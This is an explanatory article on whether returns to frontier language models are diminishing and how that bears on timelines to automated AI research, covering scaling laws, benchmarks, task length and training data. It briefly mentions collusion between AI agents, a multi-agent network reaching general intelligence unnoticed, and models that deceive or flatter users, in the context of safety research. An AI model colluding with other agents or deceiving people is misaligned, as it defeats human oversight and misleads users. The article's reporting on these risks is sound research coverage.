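# Slowing returns in frontier language models and the timeline to superhuman AI research

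## The argument from slowing returns

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write prose, computer code or plans of action on request. The most capable general models at any given time are called frontier models. Since 2024 some analysts have argued that each new generation of these models improves less than the last, and that AI able to outperform human AI researchers is therefore further off than many forecasters expect. A further step in the argument is that, until then, groups of cooperating AI systems would do the useful work, and people would have to deal with the hazards of such groups without help from an automated researcher. Leading figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that build frontier models, expect something close to the opposite.

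### How developers make and use a frontier model

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model predicts how a stretch of text continues, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the right answer slightly more probable. Over a very large number of these steps, the model learns a good deal of grammar, fact and method, because these help with prediction. Developers measure the amount of training in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. They also use scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its compute, size and data. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a commentary on essays by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, dates the pretraining phase of scaling to 2018–2024.

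Reinforcement learning comes later and uses tasks instead of text. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training shifts the model towards those that scored well. This works most readily when a machine can do the grading, for example by running tests on a program. It is much harder to score whether a research question was worth asking.

Using the finished model also takes computation, which developers call inference compute. A model can use more of it on a request by writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, and reinforcement learning has made such long chains useful. Unlike a training run, which a company pays for once, long reasoning adds to the company's costs every time somebody asks a question.

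A model on its own can answer questions or summarise a document. For a larger project it needs an agent harness, which Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes as software that breaks the project into a series of tasks a model can handle. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are examples. An agent is a model combined with tools, running in a loop until the task is done. Several agents that divide work or exchange results make up a multi-agent system. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a financial report in *Distributional AGI Safety*. A coordinating agent sends one agent to find market news and company filings, another to extract the revenue and income figures, and a third to run code that analyses the trend, then writes the summary itself. In their example, none of the four agents could have produced the report alone.

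### Why AI companies want to automate AI research

AI research is mostly done on computers, by highly paid people, at the companies that build the AI tools. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. It divides the research work roughly into two jobs. Research engineers write code for experiments, keep runs from crashing, fix bugs and collect data. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve the available computing power. At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with the engineering.

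One reason to automate as much of this as possible is competition, since a company that does research faster may pull ahead of its rivals. A bigger reason is that progress could compound, with better AI speeding up research and faster research producing better AI. The computer scientist I. J. Good described this possibility in 1964 as an "intelligence explosion". Toner and colleagues note that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The end point in many forecasts is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning a system better than the best people at all the work of improving AI, including choosing its direction.

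There is also a safety motive for automating AI research, and it is why slowing returns would be worrying. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that making very powerful AI safe is plausibly a huge amount of difficult work, that it might have to happen very fast, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. He therefore thinks it is important to reach AI that can do alignment research (work on getting AI systems to behave as intended) at least as well as top human experts. If such AI comes late, people must deal with whatever arrives before it using mostly their own labour.

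### The five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Extra investment in frontier models buys less and less.
2. Core capabilities, such as reasoning and keeping to a long task, therefore improve more slowly.
3. Superhuman research ability depends on those capabilities.
4. It therefore arrives later than forecasts that extend recent trends say.
5. In the meantime, useful work will need many agents working together.

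Conclusion: people will face the problems of multi-agent systems before automated researchers can help to solve them.

"Returns" could mean the gain per dollar or per model generation, among other things, and "needed" could mean indispensable or merely cheaper. The argument also combines claims from several authors, none of whom makes the whole argument.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, accepts the first two premises. In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, written in spring 2024, he plotted scores on MMLU, a widely used benchmark. He found huge gains from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but little gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, released thirteen months later. Because scores near 100% have little room to rise, he also looked at the *New York Times* word puzzle Connections, where the models were still far from a perfect score, and found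 the same flattening. His plots compare releases but do not account for cost.

Ord gives a version of premises 1 to 4 that does depend on cost. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. This means the error falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05, and a second halving would take another millionfold increase. According to the commentary's summary of his essays, reinforcement learning does not avoid the need for large increases in compute, because a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning gives about the same gain as a threefold increase in inference compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he adds that reinforcement learning helps only with capabilities whose results can earn a verifiable reward. He expects appreciable slowing from 2027 on, and did not predict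 it for 2026.

*A Bear Case* (Thane Ruthenis, 2025) gives the fullest defence of the premise about research ability. Ruthenis accepts that models will keep improving on their benchmarks but doubts that the improvements add up to agency, by which he means staying on target after a task has grown far more complex than anything the model memorised in training. He argues that models acquire larger sets of templates, which fool people for longer, and that training on checkable tasks does not carry over to other tasks. Autonomous research would then require a different approach, probably in the 2030s. He concedes that if AI were to solve mathematics, his other predictions might fail as well.

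Tomašev and colleagues hold the premise about many agents, but they don't base it on slowing returns. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. They argue from cost and specialisation. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will choose cheaper specialists, and the valuable product will be a system that sends each task to the right one. They foresee problems including collusion between agents, coordination failures and difficulty determining who is accountable when many agents contributed to an outcome. Such a network might also reach general intelligence without anybody noticing. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* bases a similar expectation on the length of tasks: the longer the task,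 the more time a developer saves by splitting it among agents that run in parallel.

A position paper by Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, probably comes closest to making the whole chain of argument, since it connects diminishing returns with many agents. In their analysis, a single model that learns a problem of *D* dimensions from *N* examples has an error that shrinks as *N*^(−1/*D*). With *K* specialists, each facing a task of at most *d* dimensions, the error shrinks as *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*), which is much faster when *d* is far smaller than *D*. The result assumes that some mechanism routes each task to the right specialist almost without error. Their conclusion is about the path to general intelligence, and they do not address the timing of automated AI research.

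The futurist Ramez Naam accepts much of the chain but rejects its end. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the loop by which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam also argues, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, that extra agents mostly add speed and do little for the hardest problems.

### The opposite case

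People who reject the argument can accept that returns diminish but deny that progress slows, because the inputs are growing so quickly. Second Thoughts estimates that the world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* makes the point without assuming a similar boom in the future. Better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3 each year and better hardware by about 1.4, for a combined factor of 4.2 a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. If each tenfold increase produces the same gain in capability, capability keeps rising at a steady pace even after AI's share of the economy's investment stops growing.

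Measurements of the models suggest that progress is accelerating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at 80% success this length rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to about four hours in early 2026, though he doubts that such figures carry over to real research. He also describes an investigation inside Anthropic, in which METR estimated that the company's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic had METR redact what Naam calls the most compelling evidence, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis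 Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Whichever explanation is right, an acceleration is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

AI also already does a good deal of the work of AI research. Toner and colleagues found that frontier companies use their own best models, often before releasing them to the public, to build the next ones. One successful researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company was using internal tools to generate about a thousand new environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have made himself. These are anecdotes from mid-2025, told by people who know how to pick tasks that suit the models. But the process they describe can compound. A research staff that works 20% faster produces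 a better model sooner, and that model takes over more of the work. Those who expect rapid progress think the faster research will overcome the remaining obstacles.

A more direct objection to the argument's conclusion is that automated researchers have begun to work on safety problems. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner described AI systems that propose training methods and data to correct faults in other models, such as deception and flattery of the user. Across ten kinds of fault, the strongest of these methods reduced the problem significantly, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the systems had worked on. The researchers chose faults that public benchmarks can already measure, so the experiment covers the part of safety research that is easier to check. Even so, it shows that AI systems can provide some of the promised help while multi-agent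 systems are still at an early stage.

Leading figures at the companies have said for some time that no slowdown is coming. In November 2024, amid spreading reports of a plateau, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman posted "There is no wall". Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?* presented the remark alongside Marcus's view that reaching general intelligence through scaling was a fantasy. The forecasts have since become more specific. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% probability to AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Lermen (2026) cites this forecast and warns that readers should take statements from commercial laboratories in context.

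*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the premise about many agents, as its title indicates. A stronger model may have less to gain from working in a group, so the need for large groups could shrink as models improve. The argument also relies on many agents coming before automated research, and that order may not hold. Lermen also cites a prediction by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, of a fully automated research system by 2028, and the system Pachocki has in mind is itself made up of many agents.

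## What diminishing returns means

The argument begins from the claim that extra investment in frontier models yields smaller and smaller improvements. Whether that is true depends on how one measures the investment, because returns can fall by one measure while rising by another. Improvement per unit of compute compares a model's gain with the computation used to train it. Improvement per dollar also depends on the price of chips and electricity. Improvement per year, which matters most for forecasting a date, depends on how quickly developers increase all their inputs together. Improvement per unit of research effort counts the labour of the people, or eventually the AI systems, who look for better methods.

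People easily confuse gains in efficiency with gains in capability. Marcus opened his 2024 essay with an example. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI for a wide audience, had claimed that the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. The study he linked to had measured how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, and had found that this halved roughly every eight months. The compute needed for existing capabilities can fall very quickly while the best model hardly improves.

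### The scaling law

The prediction error in a scaling law is called the loss. The lower it is, the higher the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic formula:

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

Here *C* is training compute, though the same form also works for model size or the amount of data. *L*∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The part above the floor is the reducible error. *A* sets its scale, and the exponent *α* sets how fast it shrinks as *C* grows.

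With a scaling exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts 11% of what is left but requires ten times as much additional compute. If the reducible error starts at 100, four tenfold increases reduce it to 89, 79, 71 and then 63, while compute grows 10,000-fold.

The figure of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, and is also the basis for Ord's estimate that halving the error takes a million times the compute. It is better as an illustration than as a measurement, because the OpenAI formula applied the exponent to the whole loss, with no floor. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving out the floor can easily understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times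 the compute would cut the reducible error by 21%. A floor under the loss also doesn't mean that models stop becoming more useful. A comment on *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* points to evidence that models keep getting better at other tasks, such as classification, as their loss approaches the floor.

The scaling formula has diminishing returns built in, and developers knew this when they planned their models. In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner suggested, in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks learns far less than ten times as much from a hundred more, and that language models face the same problem. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied in the comments that this had been true from the start. Gwern's *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* defines the phrase as results worse than the known scaling laws predict,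 which would be new information.

Rumours at the time about OpenAI's next large model, among others, seemed to report such a result, but they were too vague for anyone to be sure. In the same comment, Gwern listed several things that could have happened. A training run might have broken down, or the model might have learned to predict text less well than the law implied. The company might have lacked the data centres to increase compute enough. The loss might also have fallen as predicted without a matching gain on benchmarks, or benchmark scores might have improved without users noticing. A loss well above the predicted curve would be evidence that the law had failed, but a shortage of data centres has no bearing on the returns to compute.

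The formula also shows that the four measures can move in different directions. Suppose a company's reducible error starts at 100, with an exponent of 0.05. In one year the company raises its compute from 1 unit to 10, and the error falls by 11 points. The next year it raises compute from 10 units to 1,000, and the error falls by 18 points. Improvement per year has risen by two thirds, and so has improvement per researcher if the company had the same 100 researchers in both years. Improvement per added unit of compute has fallen to about 1/65 of its earlier level. If chips became 1.4 times as cost-effective in between, improvement per dollar has fallen to about 1/47.

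In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord uses an estimate that training compute grew about fourfold a year. Better algorithms added a threefold yearly gain, so effective compute grew about twelvefold a year. At an exponent of 0.05, this growth removes about 12% of the remaining reducible error each year, and keeping up that pace requires another twelvefold increase every year. Ord concludes that AI progress looks impressive as a function of time and poor as a function of resources. He adds that algorithmic progress of this kind reduces the compute needed to reach every point on the curve but doesn't change the exponent. He also allows that a model's revenue may rise much faster than its technical quality, so even steeply rising costs could pay off.

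Yearly progress can hold steady while returns to research effort fall, so the two need to be measured separately. If a company had to double its research staff every year to keep finding threefold improvements in algorithms, its yearly progress would not change, but the progress per researcher would halve each year. Forecasters measure something close to this with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

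### Tests with a ceiling

Most claims about slowing returns rest on benchmark scores rather than loss, and benchmark scores have a maximum. If the first model scores 60% on a test and each new model makes half as many mistakes as the one before, the scores are 60, 80, 90, 95 and 97.5%. The gains shrink from 20 points to 2.5 even though each model improved by the same factor. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, scores stall near 95% even if the models keep improving.

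A ceiling can also hide differences between current models. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that involve requests to online services. All the models scored between 85% and 92% when a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded, but scores ranged from 42% to 86% when all five attempts had to succeed.

Marcus wrote in April 2024 that the practical ceiling on MMLU might be 95%, and his gut sense was that the models had not yet reached it. His second test, the Connections puzzle, certainly left room for improvement. In *Connecting the Dots*, Samdarshi, Mustafa and colleagues found that the best model they tested fully solved only 18% of 438 games, fewer than even novice human players. So a ceiling does not explain why scores on that test stayed flat from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo.

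Compute is one possible explanation for the apparent lack of progress. By Ord's estimates, GPT-3 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times the compute of GPT-3. Marcus compared GPT-4 with GPT-4 Turbo without knowing whether compute had increased by a similar factor. Without a much larger model, progress over those thirteen months would look flat even if the scaling law held perfectly. The period was also unusual in that GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, for about a year. Epoch AI reports that no model since has led for much more than three months.

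Later results on Connections partly support Marcus. He was right about models that answer straight away, but he could not have foreseen the gains from training models to reason at length first. In a version of Mazur's *NYT Connections LLM Benchmark* with 436 puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo scored 28.3 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 27.9, so the plateau among OpenAI's models that answer straight away lasted at least until the end of that year. But o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length and released five months after Marcus's essay, scored 87.1. Mazur also ran a harder version on only the 100 newest puzzles, to guard against models having seen the answers in training, and the related model o1-pro still reached 81.5%.

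Two papers from the end of 2025 quantify the slowdown. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, related training compute to scores on MMLU-Pro, a newer variant of MMLU, using an S-shaped curve anchored to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. The curve passes 90% at about 10^25 operations and levels off near 95%. He concludes that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points. Elsewhere, however, he gives about 12 points per tenfold increase at 10^25 operations, where he places Claude 4.1, then 3 points at 10^26 and less than 1 beyond 10^27. By those figures, gains of one or two points apply to training runs well over ten times the size of Claude 4.1's.

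The larger weakness is that an S-curve has to flatten, and two anchor points are too few to show whether an S-curve is the right choice. Shukla tried several other families of curve and found that they agreed at high compute, but those families level off too. His result shows that MMLU-Pro will soon stop being informative, which would happen whether or not models kept improving. New scores could hardly refute him, since even a perfect model would score only five points above his ceiling. The length of task that models can complete has no such maximum, and by METR's measurements it kept growing into 2026. Shukla himself expects progress from longer reasoning and better architectures, so the "wall" in his title applies only to scaling alone.

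In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) compares yearly gains on the original MMLU with spending. The gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while what he calls research and development expenditure rose from $52 billion a year to a projected $250 billion. On these figures, a billion dollars bought about a twentieth as many points at the end as at the start. He takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement should need less human effort than the last.

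Both the scores and the spending figures in this comparison are problematic. A model that goes from 44% to 60.1% gains 16.1 points and removes 29% of its errors, while a rise from 88% to 91.6% is only 3.6 points but removes 30%. Steady progress toward a maximum score of 100% would therefore produce about the same decline in gains. The spending figures come mostly from PitchBook and CB Insights, which are best known for tracking investment in private companies, and little of that money can have gone into raising MMLU scores. El Louadi's data also stop in 2025, too early to reflect most of the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic. That acceleration is evidence against a slowdown per year, but the return per dollar could still be falling, since higher spending may explain much of the acceleration.

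### From step accuracy to task length

Even where accuracy really is levelling off, the consequences may not be. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task made of many steps, all of which have to go right. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of getting through *t* steps is *p*^*t*. To find the length at which half of all runs survive, set *p*^*t* equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

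*t* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | Steps that half of all runs survive |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, makes the feasible task ten times as long. When accuracy is close to 100%, the feasible length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Task length can therefore grow exponentially while accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75% and appears to have stopped improving on an ordinary chart.

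This argument is a good reply to anyone who infers a slowdown from a chart of percentages, but a much weaker reply to Ord's complaint about cost. If the error rate per step were inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.05, ten times the compute would lengthen the tasks a model can complete by only 12%. For that length to double every few months, the error rate per step has to halve every few months. That is far faster than the scaling law for loss would suggest, so something other than plain pretraining has to account for the rest of the improvement.

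Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words with a number attached to each, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time, but even the best of those that answered without reasoning first, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking, but the researchers did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per model family.

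In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once, let them reason, and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the formula held, Gemini's accuracy per step would be about 99.81% and GPT-5's about 99.99%, so a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point would account for an eighteenfold difference in length. They say that success on such a task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

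### Whether errors are independent

The formula assumes that a mistake is equally likely at every step and that the model never corrects one. Both assumptions are false, and they bias its result in opposite directions.

A model's earlier errors can make later ones more likely. A model with 99% accuracy at every step should last 69 turns, but Qwen3-32B lasted 15 or fewer after a near-perfect start. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Making the models larger did not help, even beyond 200 billion parameters. However, Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

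The same thing seems to happen outside the laboratory task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding agent running on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. This is weaker evidence than results from planted errors, because failed edits are more common on hard tasks, and the later edits may have failed because the tasks were hard.

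Wan and colleagues found a gap in the other direction. They built chains of up to 20 subtasks and also ran each subtask on its own. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks, so if its errors were independent, it would have about a 35% chance of completing a chain of 20. It completed 72.7% of them. Across all the models, on the chains that at least some of them could solve, the predicted rate was 41% and the actual rate was 74%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because a model could pass a chain without getting every intermediate answer right. The rest is probably because a model that can handle the early parts of a problem can usually handle the later parts too, so multiplying the separate probabilities overstates the risk of failure.

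Researchers have also tried to settle the matter using METR's data on tasks of different lengths. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute the task would take a human. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. Ord gave up this model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the risk seemed to fall as a task went on, for every AI model in the data and even more steeply for humans. If so, agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts and worse on short ones. Ord warned that the task length agents can manage with 99% reliability is deeply uncertain, because two curves that fit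 the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20.

The falling risk may be an illusion. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that the data come from different tasks, never from one task at several lengths. If some tasks suit the agent and others don't, the average risk can appear to decline even when the risk within every task is constant, because nearly all the successes among the longest tasks come from those that suit the agent. Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate the two explanations. Zhao used them and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For five frontier models in the older of METR's two data releases, the results pointed against a constant or falling average risk, while in the newer release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These findings rest on assumptions that can't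 be tested with the data, including that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer.

The step formula is a reasonable guide to why small gains matter more as accuracy approaches 100%, but its numbers are not predictions. For long runs, how often an agent notices and repairs its mistakes may matter more than how rarely it makes them, as the model in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* implies. The paper also cites a study of 1,794 runs by coding agents in which most failures began early, as mistaken beliefs, and became apparent only late. An agent with such a belief can carry out every remaining step correctly and still deliver a wrong result.

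## Returns to larger pretraining runs

The scaling law describes pretraining, so a shortfall in returns should be easiest to detect there. But companies rarely publish the loss or training compute of their frontier models, so outsiders have had to judge from leaks, benchmark scores and the models companies chose to release.

### The reports of November 2024

In November 2024, the technology news site The Information reported disappointment at OpenAI over an unreleased model known internally as Orion. The Obsolete Newsletter quotes the report at length. In May, Altman had told staff that Orion would likely be significantly better than the company's last flagship. Employees who tried the finished model found it better than its predecessors, but the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Orion was better at language tasks but perhaps not at coding, and it might cost more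 to run.

Reuters and Bloomberg reported similar trouble a few days later. According to Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall*, the three outlets together described diminishing returns at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Reuters mentioned several causes: the companies had used up nearly all the human-written training data, rising costs were producing disappointing results, and energy shortages had set back training.

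Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the most influential advocate of scaling, drew the most attention when he told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had plateaued. He said the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and the field was now back in an age of "wonder and discovery", but he added that scaling the right thing mattered more than ever.

Anthropic denied the reports. A spokesperson told Booth (2024), in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, that the company had seen no deviation from the scaling laws. Booth points out that everyone involved had something to gain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the company would have "failed deeply" if it could not produce more powerful models. Sutskever had left OpenAI to start a company with less money and computing power than its rivals, and an end to scaling would help it compete. *Is AI progress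 slowing down?* (Willison, 2024) summarises an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, who advised readers to give insiders' views less weight for this reason.

Releases in 2024 also suggested that returns to larger pretraining runs might be slowing. Booth noted that Anthropic had updated its medium-sized model, Sonnet, until it was more capable than the company's largest model, Opus, which had received no update. Google had likewise updated Gemini Pro but not the larger Gemini Ultra. The companies may have been disappointed by their largest models, or they may have found smaller models cheaper to serve.

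### GPT-4.5 and Grok 3

Two much larger models became public in February 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 and OpenAI released Orion under the name GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and a few times 10^26 for Grok 3, more than ten times as much. OpenAI published no figure for GPT-4.5, but Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had early access, wrote that each increase of 0.5 in OpenAI's version numbers meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute.

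The companies' own results show clear gains over GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for school pupils; and SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software that the model has to fix. Grok 3's scores are for the version that answers without reasoning first. The last column shows o3-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason at length.

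| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | Grok 3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 53.6 | 71.4 | 75.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 36.7 | 52.2 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.7 | 38.0 | – | 61.0 |

GPT-4.5 made 38% fewer errors than GPT-4o on the science questions but only about 11% fewer on the software repairs, which fits what The Information had heard about coding. The comparison with o3-mini was more damaging, because the small model did better on all three tests and OpenAI charged outside developers far less for it. At launch, GPT-4.5 cost them $75 per million input tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than a word), 30 times the price of GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service within five months.

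These scores don't isolate the effect of pretraining compute. The original GPT-4 scored 35.7% on GPQA, about 18 points below GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o by the same amount. GPT-4o was cheaper to use than GPT-4, and better data and training methods probably account for much of its gain. GPT-4.5 must have benefited from such improvements as well, so the extra compute explains only part of its gain, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

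### Whether the scaling law failed

Marcus told Booth that the companies had mistaken a pattern for a mathematical law and that their systems no longer met its predictions. None of the November 2024 reports included the loss figures needed to show this.

The employees described a smaller step than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, as the scaling law predicts. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Booth that GPT-4 had used about 100 times the compute of GPT-3. If Orion used ten times the compute of GPT-4, it was only half a generation further on, because two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one. At an exponent of 0.05, half a generation removes 11% of the reducible error, while a full generation removes 21%. Sevilla estimated that a full generation beyond GPT-4 would have required up to a million GPUs, the specialised chips used for training. The largest such cluster that Booth could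 point to, Musk's in Memphis, had 100,000.

Expectations had also exceeded what the scaling law predicted. Sevilla's impression from conversations at OpenAI and Anthropic was that people there had expected a model that could already write a PhD thesis. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. It estimated that a billion-dollar model would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar model 90%. The best systems had already beaten those figures, because users had found more inventive ways to apply existing models.

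Even real gains can be hard for users to see. Karpathy found GPT-4.5 a little better at everything but struggled to point to how. He posted five pairs of answers, each with one from GPT-4 and one from GPT-4.5, and asked his readers to vote. They preferred the older model's answer in four of the five. The poll was small and informal, but it shows how a tenfold increase in compute could look like no progress to people who only chat with the model. Business customers may not have been looking for the improvement. A Gartner analyst told Tech Brew that he had yet to meet a chief information officer who wanted a model with ten trillion parameters instead of eight trillion.

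The evidence from 2024 and 2025 is consistent with the scaling law still holding, but with the predicted gains costing too much for the improvement customers noticed. It doesn't rule out that gains fell somewhat short of the law's predictions, but returns per dollar were diminishing in either case.

### A cheaper source of gains

A company will stop enlarging its pretraining runs if another kind of training improves its models more per dollar, even if the scaling law still holds. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably the first major GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, and gives this as the reason.

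The reason was the arrival of reasoning models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that, on certain science and mathematics tests, the benefit of reasoning is equivalent to ten times the training compute. If a pretraining run costs $100 million and teaching the model to reason costs another $10 million, the resulting model would do as well on those tests as a model without reasoning from a $1 billion run. These dollar figures are illustrative, but at anything like that ratio, the next dollar would be better spent on reasoning than on pretraining.

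OpenAI could in principle have scaled up the later stages of training for GPT-4.5 too. Epoch AI says that OpenAI had limited compute and close competitors, and that doing this with such a large model would have taken more compute and time. A smaller model let OpenAI run more experiments and release the result sooner. Sophie Lebrecht, chief operating officer of the Allen Institute for AI, had described the same incentive in 2024, when she told Tech Brew that performance in pretraining was saturated but that the training after it had a great deal of room for improvement.

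Epoch AI expected the shift to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of the training budget, so developers could multiply their spending on it several times over without raising the total much. Once reinforcement learning costs about as much as pretraining, each further increase of that kind requires a substantially larger budget, and a larger base model becomes attractive again.

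The timing also shows that a pause in one kind of scaling is poor evidence of a general slowdown. Epoch AI dates the start of faster progress on its Capabilities Index to early 2024. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that people were saying just then that pretraining had hit a wall.

### How much text is left

A shortage of text would be a more lasting obstacle than a temporary change in prices. Metavert's *Scaling Hypothesis vs Inference Scaling* gives the usual projection that public text will run out between 2026 and 2032, a range Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2024. They estimated the stock of usable public text written by humans at about 300 trillion tokens, and expected developers to exhaust it sooner if they trained models on unusually large amounts of text.

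A rough calculation shows how close the limit is. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. A rule from research at DeepMind in 2022 recommends about 20 tokens per parameter for the best result at a given compute. Together these give the ideal number of tokens *D* for a training compute of *C*:

*D* = √(20 × *C* / 6)

A run of 10^27 operations would need about 58 trillion tokens, a fifth of the stock. The whole stock would be enough for a run of about 3 × 10^28 operations, which would come less than two and a half years later if compute grows fourfold a year. But developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 100 times the recommended amount. A large model trained this way would exhaust the stock much earlier.

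The total also does not reflect differences in quality. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Booth that good data is especially scarce for reasoning and mathematics, but he did not conclude that progress would slow overall. He thinks each tenfold increase in scale has always required new innovations, and that scaling without them may not be enough.

The simplest way to get more from a limited supply of text is to train on it repeatedly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as the same amount of new text. The benefit of further passes shrank and eventually disappeared. By the formula above, four times the usable text supports 16 times the compute, which is two more years of growth at the recent rate. The experiments used models much smaller than today's, so the result may not fully carry over.

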